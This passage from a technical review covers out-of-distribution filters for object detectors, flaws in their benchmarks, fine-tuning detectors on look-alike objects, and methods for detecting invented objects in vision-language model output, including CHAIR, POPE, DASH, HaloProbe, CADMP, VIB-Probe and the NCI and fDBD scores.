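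|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72% | 75% | 81% | 79% |
| Energy | 57% | 60% | 60% | 56% |
| Mahalanobis | 97% | 98% | 57% | 59% |
| KNN | 60% | 61% | 43% | 39% |
| VOS | 46% | 54% | 46% | 37% |
| SAFE | 51% | 24% | 24% | 14% |
| PLUM | 44% | 29% | 24% | 14% |

On VOC, the Mahalanobis filter did slightly worse than random filtering (95%). The main causes are where it takes the features from and how it sets the threshold, rather than the distance itself, since PLUM uses a version of the same distance and is among the best methods in every column.

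PLUM differs from the standard filter in two main ways. It reads features from the last stage of the backbone, the general-purpose part of the network, whereas the standard filter reads them from one of the last layers before the class scores. Those late layers only have to separate the known classes, so they can discard features that distinguish a camel from a horse. PLUM also compares each box only with familiar boxes in the same size range, and treats boxes that touch the edge of the image separately. Small objects have different features from large ones, so a filter with one threshold can mistake a small familiar object for an unfamiliar one.

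The two changes help much more together than separately. On VOC, the distance had an average AUROC of 0.59 at the late layer. Measuring it at the backbone instead raised this to 0.74, comparing like with like at the late layer raised it to 0.65, and doing both raised it to 0.93.

### Errors in the standard test

All the figures in the table use a test design that *VOS* introduced. The object detector is trained on VOC or BDD100K and then run on photographs from COCO and OpenImages that supposedly contain none of its classes. Every box it draws on these photographs counts as a false detection, and every box it draws on test images from its own dataset counts as genuine, regardless of what the box contains.

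In *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked a supposedly unfamiliar test set and found that about 13% of the objects the model detected in it belonged to known classes. For example, some pictures contained cars, and "car" was one of the model's classes. A good filter should let a car through, but the test counts this as a failure.

Suppose a model draws 1,000 boxes on the unfamiliar photographs, and 130 of them are really on known objects. If the filter passes 40% of the 870 false boxes and 95% of the 130 correct ones, about 472 boxes pass. Because the correct boxes are counted as false, the measured FPR95 is 47%, although the true figure is 40%. He et al. found that these mistakes had inflated FPR95 by 5.6 to 9.9 points. The error also penalises good object detectors, since a model that finds more of the overlooked cars has more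 correct detections counted as false.

In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) independently found the same problem. The unfamiliar photographs contained people and parts of people, some labelled and some not. They also contained dining tables, a VOC class, but the annotators had labelled only the cutlery, glasses and food on them.

The opposite error, in which unfamiliar objects appear in the images used to represent familiar data, loosens the filter's threshold. He et al. found penguins and camels in such images. Suppose the threshold is set to reject 50 of 1,000 boxes from these images, or 5%, and 20 of the boxes are on unlabelled camels that the filter correctly flags as unfamiliar. The camels account for 20 of the rejections, so the filter rejects only 30 of the 980 boxes on familiar objects. It therefore keeps 97% of the familiar objects instead of the intended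 95%, and the looser threshold also lets more unfamiliar objects through.

Atypical but genuine objects also loosen the threshold. A car that is almost entirely hidden may have features far from those of other cars, and a filter that must keep 95% of all detections has to extend its limits to include many such cases. When He and colleagues removed outliers from the familiar data in one test with OpenImages, FPR95 fell from 54% to 45% for KNN and from 53% to 45% for BAM, but stayed at 93% for Energy. Unlike removing camels from the familiar data, which corrects a mistake, removing hidden cars makes the test easier than real use, where hidden cars will appear and the filter may reject them.

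Energy also does far worse on YOLO models (93%) than on Faster R-CNN (56–60% in the earlier table). One likely reason is that energy suits models that apply a softmax across classes, while YOLO models score each class separately.

Another flaw is that the familiar and unfamiliar photographs come from different collections, so a filter can do well by recognising the collection. Lee and colleagues tested this with boxes that contained no detected object. A filter that responds only to objects should have an AUROC of 0.5 on these boxes. With BDD100K as the familiar data, SAFE's AUROC differed from 0.5 by more than 0.43, so it separated the collections almost perfectly from background alone. In another check, they also took the genuine VOC-class objects from COCO photographs, so both groups came from the same collection. SAFE's AUROC fell by 0.28, from about 0.79 to about 0.51, which is close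 to chance.

SAFE's training may explain this, because it learns to notice subtle changes to an image, and image collections differ in such details as well as in their objects. PLUM's result changed by less than 0.01 in the same check, but it can also be affected. With VOC and OpenImages, its AUROC on the empty boxes was 0.74. Lee and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis in which most of VOS's advantage disappeared when both groups of objects came from COCO.

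### Treating look-alikes as background

Better test data lowers the measured error but doesn't remove any false detections. He et al. therefore used a four-step process to fine-tune the detector on pictures of things that resemble its classes but don't belong to them.

1. They asked a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to suggest look-alike categories for each known class from Caltech 256, a collection of photographs that each show one main object, and checked the suggestions by hand.
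2. They collected about 2,000 photographs from these categories and used a second object detector to remove any that contained a known class.
3. They trained the model for 20 more rounds on its original data and the new photographs together, treating everything in the new photographs as background.
4. They chose a version of the model that balanced fewer false detections against accuracy on the known classes.

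The classification loss is the sum of two terms:

L = L(original images) + λ × L(look-alike images)

The first term still rewards correct labels. In the second, every label is wrong, so the model can reduce the loss only by lowering its scores. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a score of 0.8 for "person" on a look-alike gives a loss of −ln(0.2) = 1.61, while a score of 0.05 gives a loss of only 0.05. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the original task.

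The test used two new sets of roughly 1,000 OpenImages photographs each, checked by hand to confirm that they contained no known classes. Near-OoD images show things that resemble the known classes, and far-OoD images show very different things or only background. On near-OoD images, a YOLOv10 model trained on BDD100K made 708 false detections before fine-tuning and 145 afterwards. Adding a KNN filter reduced these to 78. On far-OoD images, the corresponding counts were 641, 136 and 83. Together, fine-tuning and the filter reduced false detections across both sets by 88%, while AP on the known classes fell by about one point.

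Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. The filter alone left 297 of the 708 near-OoD detections, about twice as many as fine-tuning alone. It let through 54% of the false detections that remained after fine-tuning, compared with 42% on the original model, which would be expected if fine-tuning removes the easy cases first. The other filters were weaker still. On the same near-OoD images, with outliers removed from the familiar data, the fine-tuned model had an FPR95 of 67% with BAM, 79% with MSP and 90% with energy.

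Wu and colleagues also found that the model's average confidence on near-OoD images fell from 0.46 to 0.29 during fine-tuning. On familiar images, its activity shifted from the background toward the object. They suggest that the look-alike photographs trained the model not to detect an object based on a typical background alone.

Some errors remained after both the fine-tuning and the filter. With VOC's classes, the model still labelled a white tiger cub as a cat, a monkey on grass as a bird, an offshore drilling platform as a boat, and a sculpture of a clothed bear as a person. Some of these objects closely resemble the wrong class, and others appear in a setting typical of it.

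### Other object detectors and single problem classes

Wu and colleagues extended the method to Faster R-CNN and to RT-DETR, which outputs a fixed number of predictions like the transformer design described earlier. For RT-DETR they used the same procedure as for YOLO. Faster R-CNN needed an extra rule because it normally ignores the background probability when assigning a label. A candidate with probabilities of 0.5 for background and 0.4 for "car" can therefore still be labelled a car. The new rule discards any candidate whose most probable label is background. The fine-tuning then penalised errors on look-alikes ten times as heavily as errors on ordinary images.

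The table gives the number of false detections on near-OoD images. The YOLOv10 rows come from He and colleagues.

| Known classes | Object detector | Original | With KNN filter | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | YOLOv10 | 708 | 297 | 145 | 78 |
| BDD100K | Faster R-CNN | 2,576 | 1,302 | 394 | 207 |
| BDD100K | RT-DETR | 3,145 | 1,952 | 967 | 525 |
| VOC | YOLOv10 | 991 | 424 | 364 | 195 |
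| VOC | Faster R-CNN | 2,150 | 1,332 | 1,201 | 710 |
| VOC | RT-DETR | 2,311 | 1,643 | 964 | 386 |

The starting counts depend partly on each model's confidence threshold, so they don't show which design is best. Fine-tuning helped in every row, but less with VOC than with BDD100K. Wu and colleagues repeated the YOLOv10 experiment and found a combined reduction of 91% on BDD100K.

Fine-tuning also works when a particular object is already known to cause false detections, and it needs few photographs. Models trained on BDD100K often labelled horses as pedestrians. After fine-tuning with 100 photographs of horses as background examples, false pedestrian detections on the other 900 or so photographs fell from over 1,000 to roughly 300. In a second experiment, 64 photographs removed more than 60% of the false detections and 200 removed more than 80%, with little gain beyond that.

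Other methods use vision-language models. *UNI-OOD* (2026) criticises earlier methods of this kind for assuming that each image has one dominant object, and assesses individual objects as well as the whole image.

### Real objects that disappear too

A filter that keeps 95% of genuine detections overall can still reject most of the objects in a particular group. Lee and colleagues sorted genuine detections by size and by whether the box touched the edge of the image, then applied a single threshold that rejected 5% in total. On BDD100K, MSP rejected 46% of the worst-affected group and VOS rejected 67%. PLUM, which ranks boxes within each group, rejected 5.8%. These errors could matter a great deal in traffic, because a car entering the picture from the side touches the edge. PLUM spreads wrongly rejected objects more evenly across the groups it is given, but doesn't reduce their total number.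 Unusual vehicles of ordinary size could still be rejected disproportionately, because they don't form one of these groups.

Fine-tuning carries a similar risk, because it teaches the model to treat things that closely resemble its classes as background. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned with the look-alike categories whose names were closest in meaning to the known classes, near-OoD detections fell from 770 to 143 and AP fell from 26.3 to 24.6. With the most distant categories, detections fell to 226 and AP only to 25.2. When they used the language model's suggestions instead, the relative drop in AP was about 5% over all objects and 7% for small ones.

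These AP figures may understate the loss, because AP can stay almost the same even if the model's confidence in many real objects drops below the user's threshold. On BDD100K, for example, Wu and colleagues' background rule for Faster R-CNN lowered AP by only 1.2 points, but recall fell from 72% to 64%. Precision rose from 61% to 76%, which may be a good trade for some uses, but neither change is visible from AP alone. Anyone who fine-tunes a model this way should therefore also measure recall at the threshold they will use, especially for rare and partly hidden objects.

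Unfamiliar objects can matter even though the model has no name for them. In the standard test, Montoya and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K drew no box on 59% of the OpenImages photographs. AUROC and FPR95 measure only the boxes that the model draws, so missing an object affects neither. Montoya and colleagues removed the known classes from the test photographs, sorted the photographs by their similarity to the training data, and measured the share of labelled unfamiliar objects that each system found and marked as unknown. The share was about 14% on the most similar photographs. On the least similar, it was about 3% for filters that use class scores and 9% for those that use features. Objects that resembled the known classes were easier to find but also more likely to get a wrong label.

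By these measures, a model that ignores every horse has no false detections of horses, but it is unsafe for driving. A filter can relabel the false pedestrian as "unknown" and keep the box, so the car can still brake. Fine-tuning the detector to treat horses as background removes the box. This suits a system that counts pedestrians, but a car then needs another way to detect the obstacle.

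## How are invented objects found in what vision-language models write?

The filters described so far reject boxes, but a vision-language model's answer usually contains no boxes, so a hallucination detector has to connect each object word to the picture some other way. Two influential benchmarks are CHAIR, which counts invented objects in captions, and POPE, which tests models with yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture.

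### Counting invented objects in captions

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, which consists of two scores:

CHAIRᵢ = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with an invented object / all captions

In one example, a model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" about a photograph with no bench. The caption mentions three objects and one is invented, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/3 and CHAIRₛ is 1. A second model left out the bench and scored 0 on both. For the two captions together, CHAIRᵢ is 1/5 and CHAIRₛ is 1/2. The caption with the bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure that compares captions with ones people have written, while the correct caption scored only 0.54.

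The software recognises only COCO's 80 classes, so an invented chandelier isn't counted as a hallucination. A list of synonyms maps "player" to "person", and a rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as real if it appears in COCO's labels or in the captions people wrote for the photograph. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using only one of these sources made the hallucination rate too high. COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, for example, and people leave many objects out of their captions.

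*Plausible May Not Be Faithful* extended CHAIR to 139 categories to cover NoCaps, a collection with many objects that COCO lacks. One model, VinVL Base, invented an object in 10.0% of its captions on COCO and 21.2% on unfamiliar NoCaps images. Further training to raise its CIDEr score increased these rates to 10.9% and 32.1%.

CHAIR scores also depend on the prompt. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked models for either "a short caption" or "a brief description". With the second wording, captions by the model LLaVA were about 40% longer, and its CHAIRᵢ rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. The change in wording also moved LLaVA from slightly ahead of another model, MultiModal-GPT, to slightly behind it.

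### POPE and the habit of answering "yes"

Li and colleagues therefore proposed POPE, which replaces captions with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Their main test used 500 COCO photographs, with three questions about present objects and three about absent ones for each. The software picks the absent objects in one of three ways:

- "random" takes any absent object;
- "popular" takes the objects that are most common in the whole collection;
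- "adversarial" takes the objects that most often appear alongside those in the photograph.

The popular and adversarial questions target the mistakes models usually make. In captions by four models, roughly half of the invented objects were among the ten most common objects in COCO. The best model in the test, InstructBLIP, answered 89% of the random questions correctly, 81% of the popular ones and 74% of the adversarial ones.

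On POPE, MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to almost every question. Half of the objects asked about are present, so it had an accuracy of 50%, a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and a respectable-looking F1 of 0.67. Accuracy can also hide a weaker bias towards "yes". Suppose one model is right about 98% of present objects and 70% of absent ones, and another is right about 70% of present objects and 98% of absent ones. Both have an accuracy of 84%, but the first reports 30 of every 100 absent objects and the second reports two. POPE results are therefore much more useful when they include the share of "yes" answers or a separate accuracy for absent objects.

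The tendency to answer "yes" also weakens one of the arguments for POPE. Li and colleagues reworded the question in four ways and found that LLaVA's F1 stayed between 0.667 and 0.687. But a model that always answers "yes" gets 0.667, so the stable score mainly reflects LLaVA's constant "yes". A second check is more convincing. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 2,748 objects in total, and their captions mentioned only five of these.

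POPE also inherits COCO's labelling errors. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled POPE's photographs and found more errors in some subsets than in others. The ranking of models changed notably with the new labels. *DASH* examined 137 questions that the model PaliGemma supposedly got wrong by answering "yes". The object was in the picture in 25.5% of cases and arguably there in another 22.6%, so only about half of these answers were clear hallucinations.

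### Searching for pictures that cause a false "yes"

DASH looks for hallucinations outside COCO, in a collection of billions of web images. It works in three stages.

1. For each object, a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might cause a false "yes" but don't include the object. In a second version, DASH generates an image from each description and adjusts it to minimise −ln p(yes) − ln(1 − p(object)). The first probability is the vision-language model's probability of answering "yes", and the second is the confidence of OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector, that the object is there.
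2. Each description or generated image retrieves 20 similar real images. DASH keeps those for which the model answers "yes" and OWLv2's confidence is below 0.1.
3. Each remaining image retrieves 50 more like it. DASH repeats the check and groups the results, which shows whether the mistake is systematic or a one-off.

The second term in the formula stops DASH from simply adding the object to the image. If p(yes) is 0.9 and p(object) is 0.05, the loss is 0.16, but if p(object) is also 0.9, the loss rises to 2.41.

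Across 380 objects and three models, DASH found more than 950,000 images in which a model hallucinated an object, in over 19,000 groups. Some of the mistakes make sense, such as when PaliGemma hallucinated a cello in pictures of sheet music or a ptarmigan on an empty mountainside. Others are stranger, such as when it hallucinated leopards in pictures of beads, or when a LLaVA-NeXT model hallucinated a dam in pictures of cartoon frogs.

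These counts rely on OWLv2 being right that the object is absent. People checked ten images per object from the second version of DASH on PaliGemma. The object was present in 5.2% of them, and 7.8% were ambiguous. The low threshold also makes OWLv2 reject many images that don't contain the object, but this only reduces the number of examples DASH finds.

The researchers then built a smaller benchmark, DASH-B, from 1,341 images in which two other models, Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL, had reported objects that were not there. Two people confirmed that the objects were absent. The table shows how often four further models correctly answered "no" when asked about an absent object.

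| Model | POPE | DASH-B |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 97% | 41% |
| Ovis2 8B | 95% | 45% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 96% | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93% | 77% |

GPT-4o-mini gave a valid answer for only 77.5% of the POPE images, so its POPE figure covers only those. DASH-B is difficult by design and doesn't measure how often these models hallucinate in ordinary use. It does show that a model that scores 95% on POPE can still make many errors on other images.

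### Signals from inside the model

Users don't have the labels that benchmarks rely on, so a hallucination detector must judge each object word from the picture and whatever signals the model provides. Several methods use the model's internal states.

Internal confidence passes the hidden state of each image patch through the step that normally turns a hidden state into word probabilities. If "fork" gets a high probability at some patch, the model has probably detected something fork-like there. If it doesn't at any patch, the word is suspect. GLSim instead measures how similar the object word's representation is to those of particular image regions and of the whole image.

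Attention-based methods measure how much the model draws on the image when it writes an object word. SVAR adds up the attention weights on image tokens, and DHCP trains a classifier on the full pattern of weights across the network.

Masking methods hide part of the picture and check whether the answer changes. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, combine masking with attention in a method called CADMP. For each object word, they average the attention on each image token over all the heads (parallel attention units) in a layer, and rescale the averages to sum to 1. They then measure how far this distribution p moves from one layer to the next:

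Kᵢ = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / pᵢ₋₁)

The sum is over the image tokens, and i is the layer. If two regions have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in one layer and 0.2 and 0.8 in the next, K is 0.83. If the weights stay the same, K is 0. In Qwen2.5-VL, invented objects had larger shifts than real ones, mainly around layers 8 to 16.

CADMP next finds the largest shift and takes the attention map from the layer just before it. It paints grey over the 30% of the picture that received the most attention, runs the model again and compares the word's new probability with the original. The probability should fall if the word depended on the covered area. A small classifier then uses all the shifts, the two probabilities and their difference to produce a risk score.

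The table gives AUROCs for object words in captions of COCO photographs, with CHAIR supplying the labels.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL-2.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Internal confidence | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GLSim | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| SVAR | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| DHCP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| CADMP | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Nearly all of CADMP's success on captions comes from the attention shifts, which reach AUROCs of 0.86, 0.80 and 0.86 without masking. The masking features alone, which include the word's original probability, reach 0.73, 0.66 and 0.58, hardly better than token probability alone. Adding them to the attention shifts raises the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02, which may not justify running the model a second time.

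CADMP's advantage also mostly disappears on yes-or-no questions. On POPE, a simple entropy score came within 0.02 of CADMP on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, and beat it by 0.02 on InternVL-2.5. The gap was larger on questions about how objects relate to each other, where CADMP scored 0.73 with Qwen2.5-VL and entropy scored 0.55. When Wen and colleagues trained CADMP on POPE and tested it on VOC photographs, or the reverse, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.10 lower than when they trained and tested it on the same dataset.

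An earlier masking method, EAZY, uses the opposite rule. It removes only the few image tokens that received the most attention, and flags the object if the model then stops mentioning it. The two rules may be compatible. A real dog usually covers many patches, so it is still recognisable after a few are removed, but greying out 30% of the picture should hide most of it. An invented one may depend on a single misleading patch.

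### Attention and position in the caption

On average, a vision-language model attends less to the image when it names an invented object than when it names a real one, but *HaloProbe* shows that this average is misleading. In captions by LLaVA-1.5, attention to the image declines as the caption gets longer, and invented objects tend to come later. At most positions, the model attends to the image as much for invented objects as for real ones, or more.

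This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses when groups are combined. Suppose that early in a caption, real objects have an average attention of 0.30 and invented ones 0.32, and that later the averages are 0.10 and 0.12. If 80% of real objects but only 20% of invented ones come early, the overall averages are 0.26 for real objects and 0.16 for invented ones. Repetition has a similar effect, because first mentions draw more attention to the image than later ones, and captions usually mention an invented object only once.

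HaloProbe deals with this by training two networks. The first uses attention from every layer and head, together with the word probabilities. Its training data has equal numbers of real and invented objects for each combination of position and repetition, so it can't use these as shortcuts. Its output f is the probability that the object is real. The second network uses only position and repetition, and estimates g, the usual share of real objects in that situation. HaloProbe combines the two:

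p(real) = f × g / [f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g)]

If f is 0.3 and g is 0.9, as g might be early in a caption, the result is 0.79. With the same internal signal but a g of 0.5, the result is 0.30.

HaloProbe's AUROC was 0.94 on LLaVA-1.5, 0.92 on Shikra and 0.94 on MiniGPT-4. The best earlier reported result on LLaVA-1.5 was 0.90, though on a different sample of COCO photographs. HaloProbe still scored 0.82 when random noise replaced its attention and probability features, leaving only the word's position in the caption and how often the caption had mentioned the object. That is about as well as DHCP did in Wen and colleagues' test. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but any attention-based method should have to beat this simple baseline.

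HaloProbe is much weaker on unusual cases. When tested on invented objects from early in captions and real ones from near the end, it classified 62% correctly, compared with 53% for an ordinary classifier. Both are therefore likely to miss an object invented in the first sentence.

*Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures how widely attention spreads over the things in the picture. Attention can cover many patches and still be on one thing, such as a large dog, so the method uses a segmentation model to divide the image into classes such as "dog" and "sofa". It then adds up the attention within each class and computes the entropy over the classes, scaled to between 0 and 1. The reliability score is M × (1 − entropy), where M is the total attention on the image. If M is 0.4, the score is 0.36 when the entropy is 0.1 and 0.04 when it is 0.9.

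The score could be high for an invented object if the model attends strongly to the wrong object, such as a plate when it writes "fork". M is also likely to change with position in the caption, so it needs the same control as in HaloProbe.

### What the attention heads pass on

Attention weights show where a head gets its information but not what that information is. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VIB-Probe*, use the heads' outputs instead. These are vectors that combine information from the tokens in proportion to their attention weights. All the heads together produce far more numbers than a small training set can support, and many have nothing to do with hallucinations. VIB-Probe compresses them into 256 values, z, and trains on two terms:

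loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + β × KL(z)

Here y is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise, and p is the predicted probability of a hallucination. The KL term measures how far the distribution of z for this example is from a standard bell curve. The term is 0 for a value with mean 0 and variance 1, but such a value carries no information about the example. Moving the mean to 2 raises the term to 2. Training therefore pushes the network to keep only information that improves its predictions. Without the KL term, performance on detailed image descriptions dropped sharply.

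The table gives AUROCs averaged over MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL. AMBER's questions also cover attributes and relations, and M-HalDetect consists of detailed descriptions with expert labels.

| Method | POPE | AMBER | M-HalDetect | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| DHCP | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
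| VIB-Probe | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

VIB-Probe has the best averages, but its lead over DHCP is only 0.01 to 0.02. With Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the four models, the ordinary probe was slightly better on COCO captions. VIB-Probe's advantage is clearest on altered images. When Zhang and colleagues rotated, blurred or brightened the POPE images, VIB-Probe's AUROC on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 0.97 to 0.89, while the ordinary probe's fell from 0.95 to 0.77.

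VIB-Probe's 0.75 on COCO captions isn't comparable to HaloProbe's 0.94, because on captions VIB-Probe takes its signal from the last token of a sentence or marked passage, while HaloProbe judges each object word. DHCP was tested both ways on LLaVA-1.5. It scored 0.74 in Zhang and colleagues' test and 0.82 in Wen and colleagues', which judged object words.

The two papers' results differ far more on POPE, where DHCP with LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.95 in one and 0.61 in the other. Different labels may partly explain this. Zhang and colleagues' precision figures suggest that about half of their POPE examples counted as hallucinations, although LLaVA-1.5 gets only about 13% of POPE's COCO questions wrong. Until someone explains the difference, DHCP's POPE scores aren't a good guide to how well it works.

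### Checking each object with an object detector

A separate object detector can check an answer using only the text and the picture, so this approach also works for closed chatbots. The software extracts the object names from the answer and gives each one to an open-vocabulary detector. If the detector finds no matching box above its confidence threshold, the software flags that name. Woodpecker and UniHD check objects this way.

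The check can fail because open-vocabulary detectors sometimes report objects that are absent. If a caption mentions a tractor beside a golden retriever, Grounding DINO may well label the dog a tractor and so confirm the caption. The vision-language model and the detector can also make the same mistake for the same reason. In Luo and colleagues' test with edited photographs, Grounding DINO reported missing parts almost as often as present ones, so it would probably confirm a caption that mentions a spout on a kettle that has none.

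The open-vocabulary detector can also make the opposite error, missing a real object and flagging a correct word. Suppose a caption names ten objects, one of them invented, and the detector wrongly confirms 30% of invented objects and misses 10% of real ones. On average, it will flag 0.7 invented objects and 0.9 real ones per caption, so more than half of its flags will be wrong.

The best detection threshold depends on the purpose. DASH uses a very low one to make sure that the object is absent. A caption-checking system with the same threshold would accept many invented objects based on low-confidence detections.

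DASH's error rate of 5.2% would also be higher for better vision-language models, even with the same images and object detector. Suppose OWLv2 misses the object in 100 of the images that DASH searches, and the model correctly answers "yes" to all of them. DASH wrongly counts these answers as hallucinations. If the model also gives 1,900 answers that really are false, the error rate is 5%. If it gives only 100, the rate is 50%, which makes the collection useless.

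Automatic labels can change a benchmark's results substantially. Li and colleagues rebuilt POPE with labels from SEEM, a segmentation model, instead of from people, and InstructBLIP's accuracy on the adversarial questions fell from 74% to 63%. Its accuracy rose slightly on objects labelled present, so the whole drop came from objects labelled absent, where accuracy fell from about 55% to 29%. Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores to SEEM's finer categories, which make the questions harder. SEEM may also have missed objects that were in the picture, in which case some of InstructBLIP's correct answers were marked wrong.

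An object detector's mistake can also lead to physical action. Song and colleagues tested their method on a four-legged robot. A vision-language model names a target, the open-vocabulary detector YOLO-World draws a box around it, and the software turns the box into a destination. If the model names a chair that isn't there and YOLO-World detects something that looks like one, the robot will walk to that object.

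### COCO photographs and newer models

Most of this evidence comes from COCO. The main versions of CHAIR and POPE, HaloProbe's caption tests, and M-HalDetect all use its photographs. Many vision-language models were also trained on COCO, so they may make different and more frequent mistakes on other pictures, as the NoCaps and DASH-B results suggest.

The models are also old. LLaVA-1.5, Shikra and MiniGPT-4 date from 2023, and newer models invent fewer objects. In HaloProbe's tests, 52% of LLaVA-1.5's captions contained an invented object, compared with 32% for InternVL3.5 and 25% for Qwen3-VL. Fewer inventions mean a lower base rate, so a detector with the same AUROC has lower precision. The AUROC may also fall. In Wen and colleagues' caption test, every method except GLSim did worse on Qwen2.5-VL than on LLaVA-1.5.

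For Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, HaloProbe measured only how many invented objects could be removed. GPT-5 deleted the objects that the detector had flagged, which cut the share of captions with an invented object from 25% to 12% for Qwen3-VL and from 32% to 17% for InternVL3.5, with no loss in the overall score for naming the right objects. CHAIR supplied both the training labels and the final score, so the result covers only COCO's 80 classes. Invented objects outside those classes, such as a chandelier, would not have been removed or counted.

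## Which methods from image recognition work on text?

An image classifier trained only on horses, cows and dogs will label a picture of a camel as one of the three. Similarly, a language model has to choose a token from a fixed vocabulary at every step, even when it has no good grounds for any of them. Out-of-distribution (OoD) methods are designed to detect inputs like the camel, so researchers have tried them on text. Scores that measure how narrowly the model chose each token have worked fairly well, while those that measure how unusual an answer is have mostly done badly.

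### Choosing a token as classification

The last step of a language model is a classifier. Each token in the vocabulary has a weight vector w and sometimes a bias b, and the model computes the token's logit from the final hidden state z:

logit = w · z + b

A language model uses a softmax to turn its logits into probabilities, as Faster R-CNN does, so many out-of-distribution (OoD) scores designed for images can also be computed at each token of an answer. The main difference is that PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, while a vocabulary can have more than 100,000 tokens. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, describe a classifier's label for an unfamiliar object as a kind of hallucination, and argue that detecting OoD inputs and detecting hallucinations are both problems of measuring a model's uncertainty.

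The analogy has limits. The classifier mislabels the camel because it has no correct label for it, but a language model that names Sydney as Australia's capital could have written "Canberra". Unfamiliarity also predicts errors in text poorly. Models get familiar questions wrong, especially those that invite a popular misconception, and a filter for unfamiliar questions would miss these errors. It would also flag questions that models can answer correctly, such as the sum of two long numbers that never appeared together in their training data.

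### Closeness to a token and distance to a boundary

Liu and Qin, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier developed two scores for image classifiers, NCI and fDBD. Both use the weight vectors of the last layer, and a low value means a higher risk.

NCI measures how closely the hidden state points in the direction of the top token's weight vector:

NCI = cos(w, z − μ) × ‖w‖

Here w belongs to the token with the highest logit, and μ is the average hidden state over the training data.

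fDBD measures how far the hidden state would have to move before another token overtook the top one. For a top token a and a competitor c, the distance is

D = |(w_a − w_c) · z + (b_a − b_c)| / ‖w_a − w_c‖

The score divides D by the length of z − μ and averages the result over the competitors.

Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens with weight vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1) and no biases, and the hidden state is (1, 1). The logits are 2 and 1, so the first token is the top prediction. The difference between the weight vectors is (2, −1), so the distance from the hidden state to the decision boundary is |2 − 1| / √5, or about 0.45. The nearest point on the boundary is (0.6, 1.2), where both logits are 1.2. If μ is zero, dividing the distance by the length of the hidden state, √2, gives an fDBD score of 0.32. The NCI score is 0.71 × 2 = 1.41. With a hidden state of (2, 0.5), the gap between the logits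 grows from 1 to 3.5, and the fDBD and NCI scores rise to 0.76 and 1.94.

With more than two tokens, D is only a lower bound. At the point where c overtakes a, a third token may still have a higher logit than both, so the hidden state would have to move further before c had the highest logit.

The token's probability can change without changing either score, so neither score is just another form of it. If the hidden state in the example grows from (1, 1) to (10, 10), the first token's probability rises from 0.73 to over 0.9999, but fDBD and NCI stay the same because its direction hasn't changed. This could be useful, since oversized values inside a network are one reason that image models label unfamiliar objects confidently.

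### Three changes for text

Liu and colleagues had to change the scores in three ways. They tested the changes with Llama 3.2 3B on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. In one, the model has to pick the place where a revolving door also serves as a security measure (a bank). The model wrote a short chain of reasoning before each answer.

The first change replaces μ, which for an image classifier can be the average of the training images' features. This average is hard to obtain for a language model, because the training data are often secret and always enormous. The substitute is the point where the logits vary least across the vocabulary, which is where the model least favors any token over the others. A formula gives this point from the weights and biases alone. Llama 3.2 3B has no biases in its last layer, so all logits are equal when the hidden state is zero, and the substitute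 for μ is zero. NCI had an AUROC of 0.661 with this substitute and 0.628 with an average taken from CommonsenseQA's training questions, compared with 0.632 for perplexity.

Setting μ to zero removes most of what made the scores a test of familiarity, because the formulas then depend on the training data only through the model's learned weights. They measure how strongly the model favors one token over the others, which makes them closer to perplexity than to a filter for unfamiliar images. This may also be why they work on text, where familiarity is often a poor guide to truth.

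The second change limits the competitors in fDBD to the k tokens with the next-highest logits. Most tokens in the vocabulary could never fit the sentence, and their large distances could obscure the few that matter. The limit helped slightly, though the exact number hardly mattered. fDBD scored 0.682 with the whole vocabulary, 0.692 with 1,000 competitors and 0.686 with only the runner-up.

Finally, the software averages the score over all the tokens of an answer. Like perplexity, the average can hide a single uncertain token. The score also counts a near tie between "big" and "large" as uncertainty, although either word would do.

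Random sampling made little difference to the results, although the scores describe the token with the highest logit and the model may write a different one. At temperatures from 0.2 to 1, fDBD averaged 0.68 to 0.69, NCI 0.66 to 0.68 and perplexity 0.62 to 0.63. A version of NCI that used the token actually written did about as well as the original. Liu and colleagues suggest that an unlikely token usually leaves the model uncertain at the next few steps, which soon shows in the average score.

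### Results on reasoning tasks

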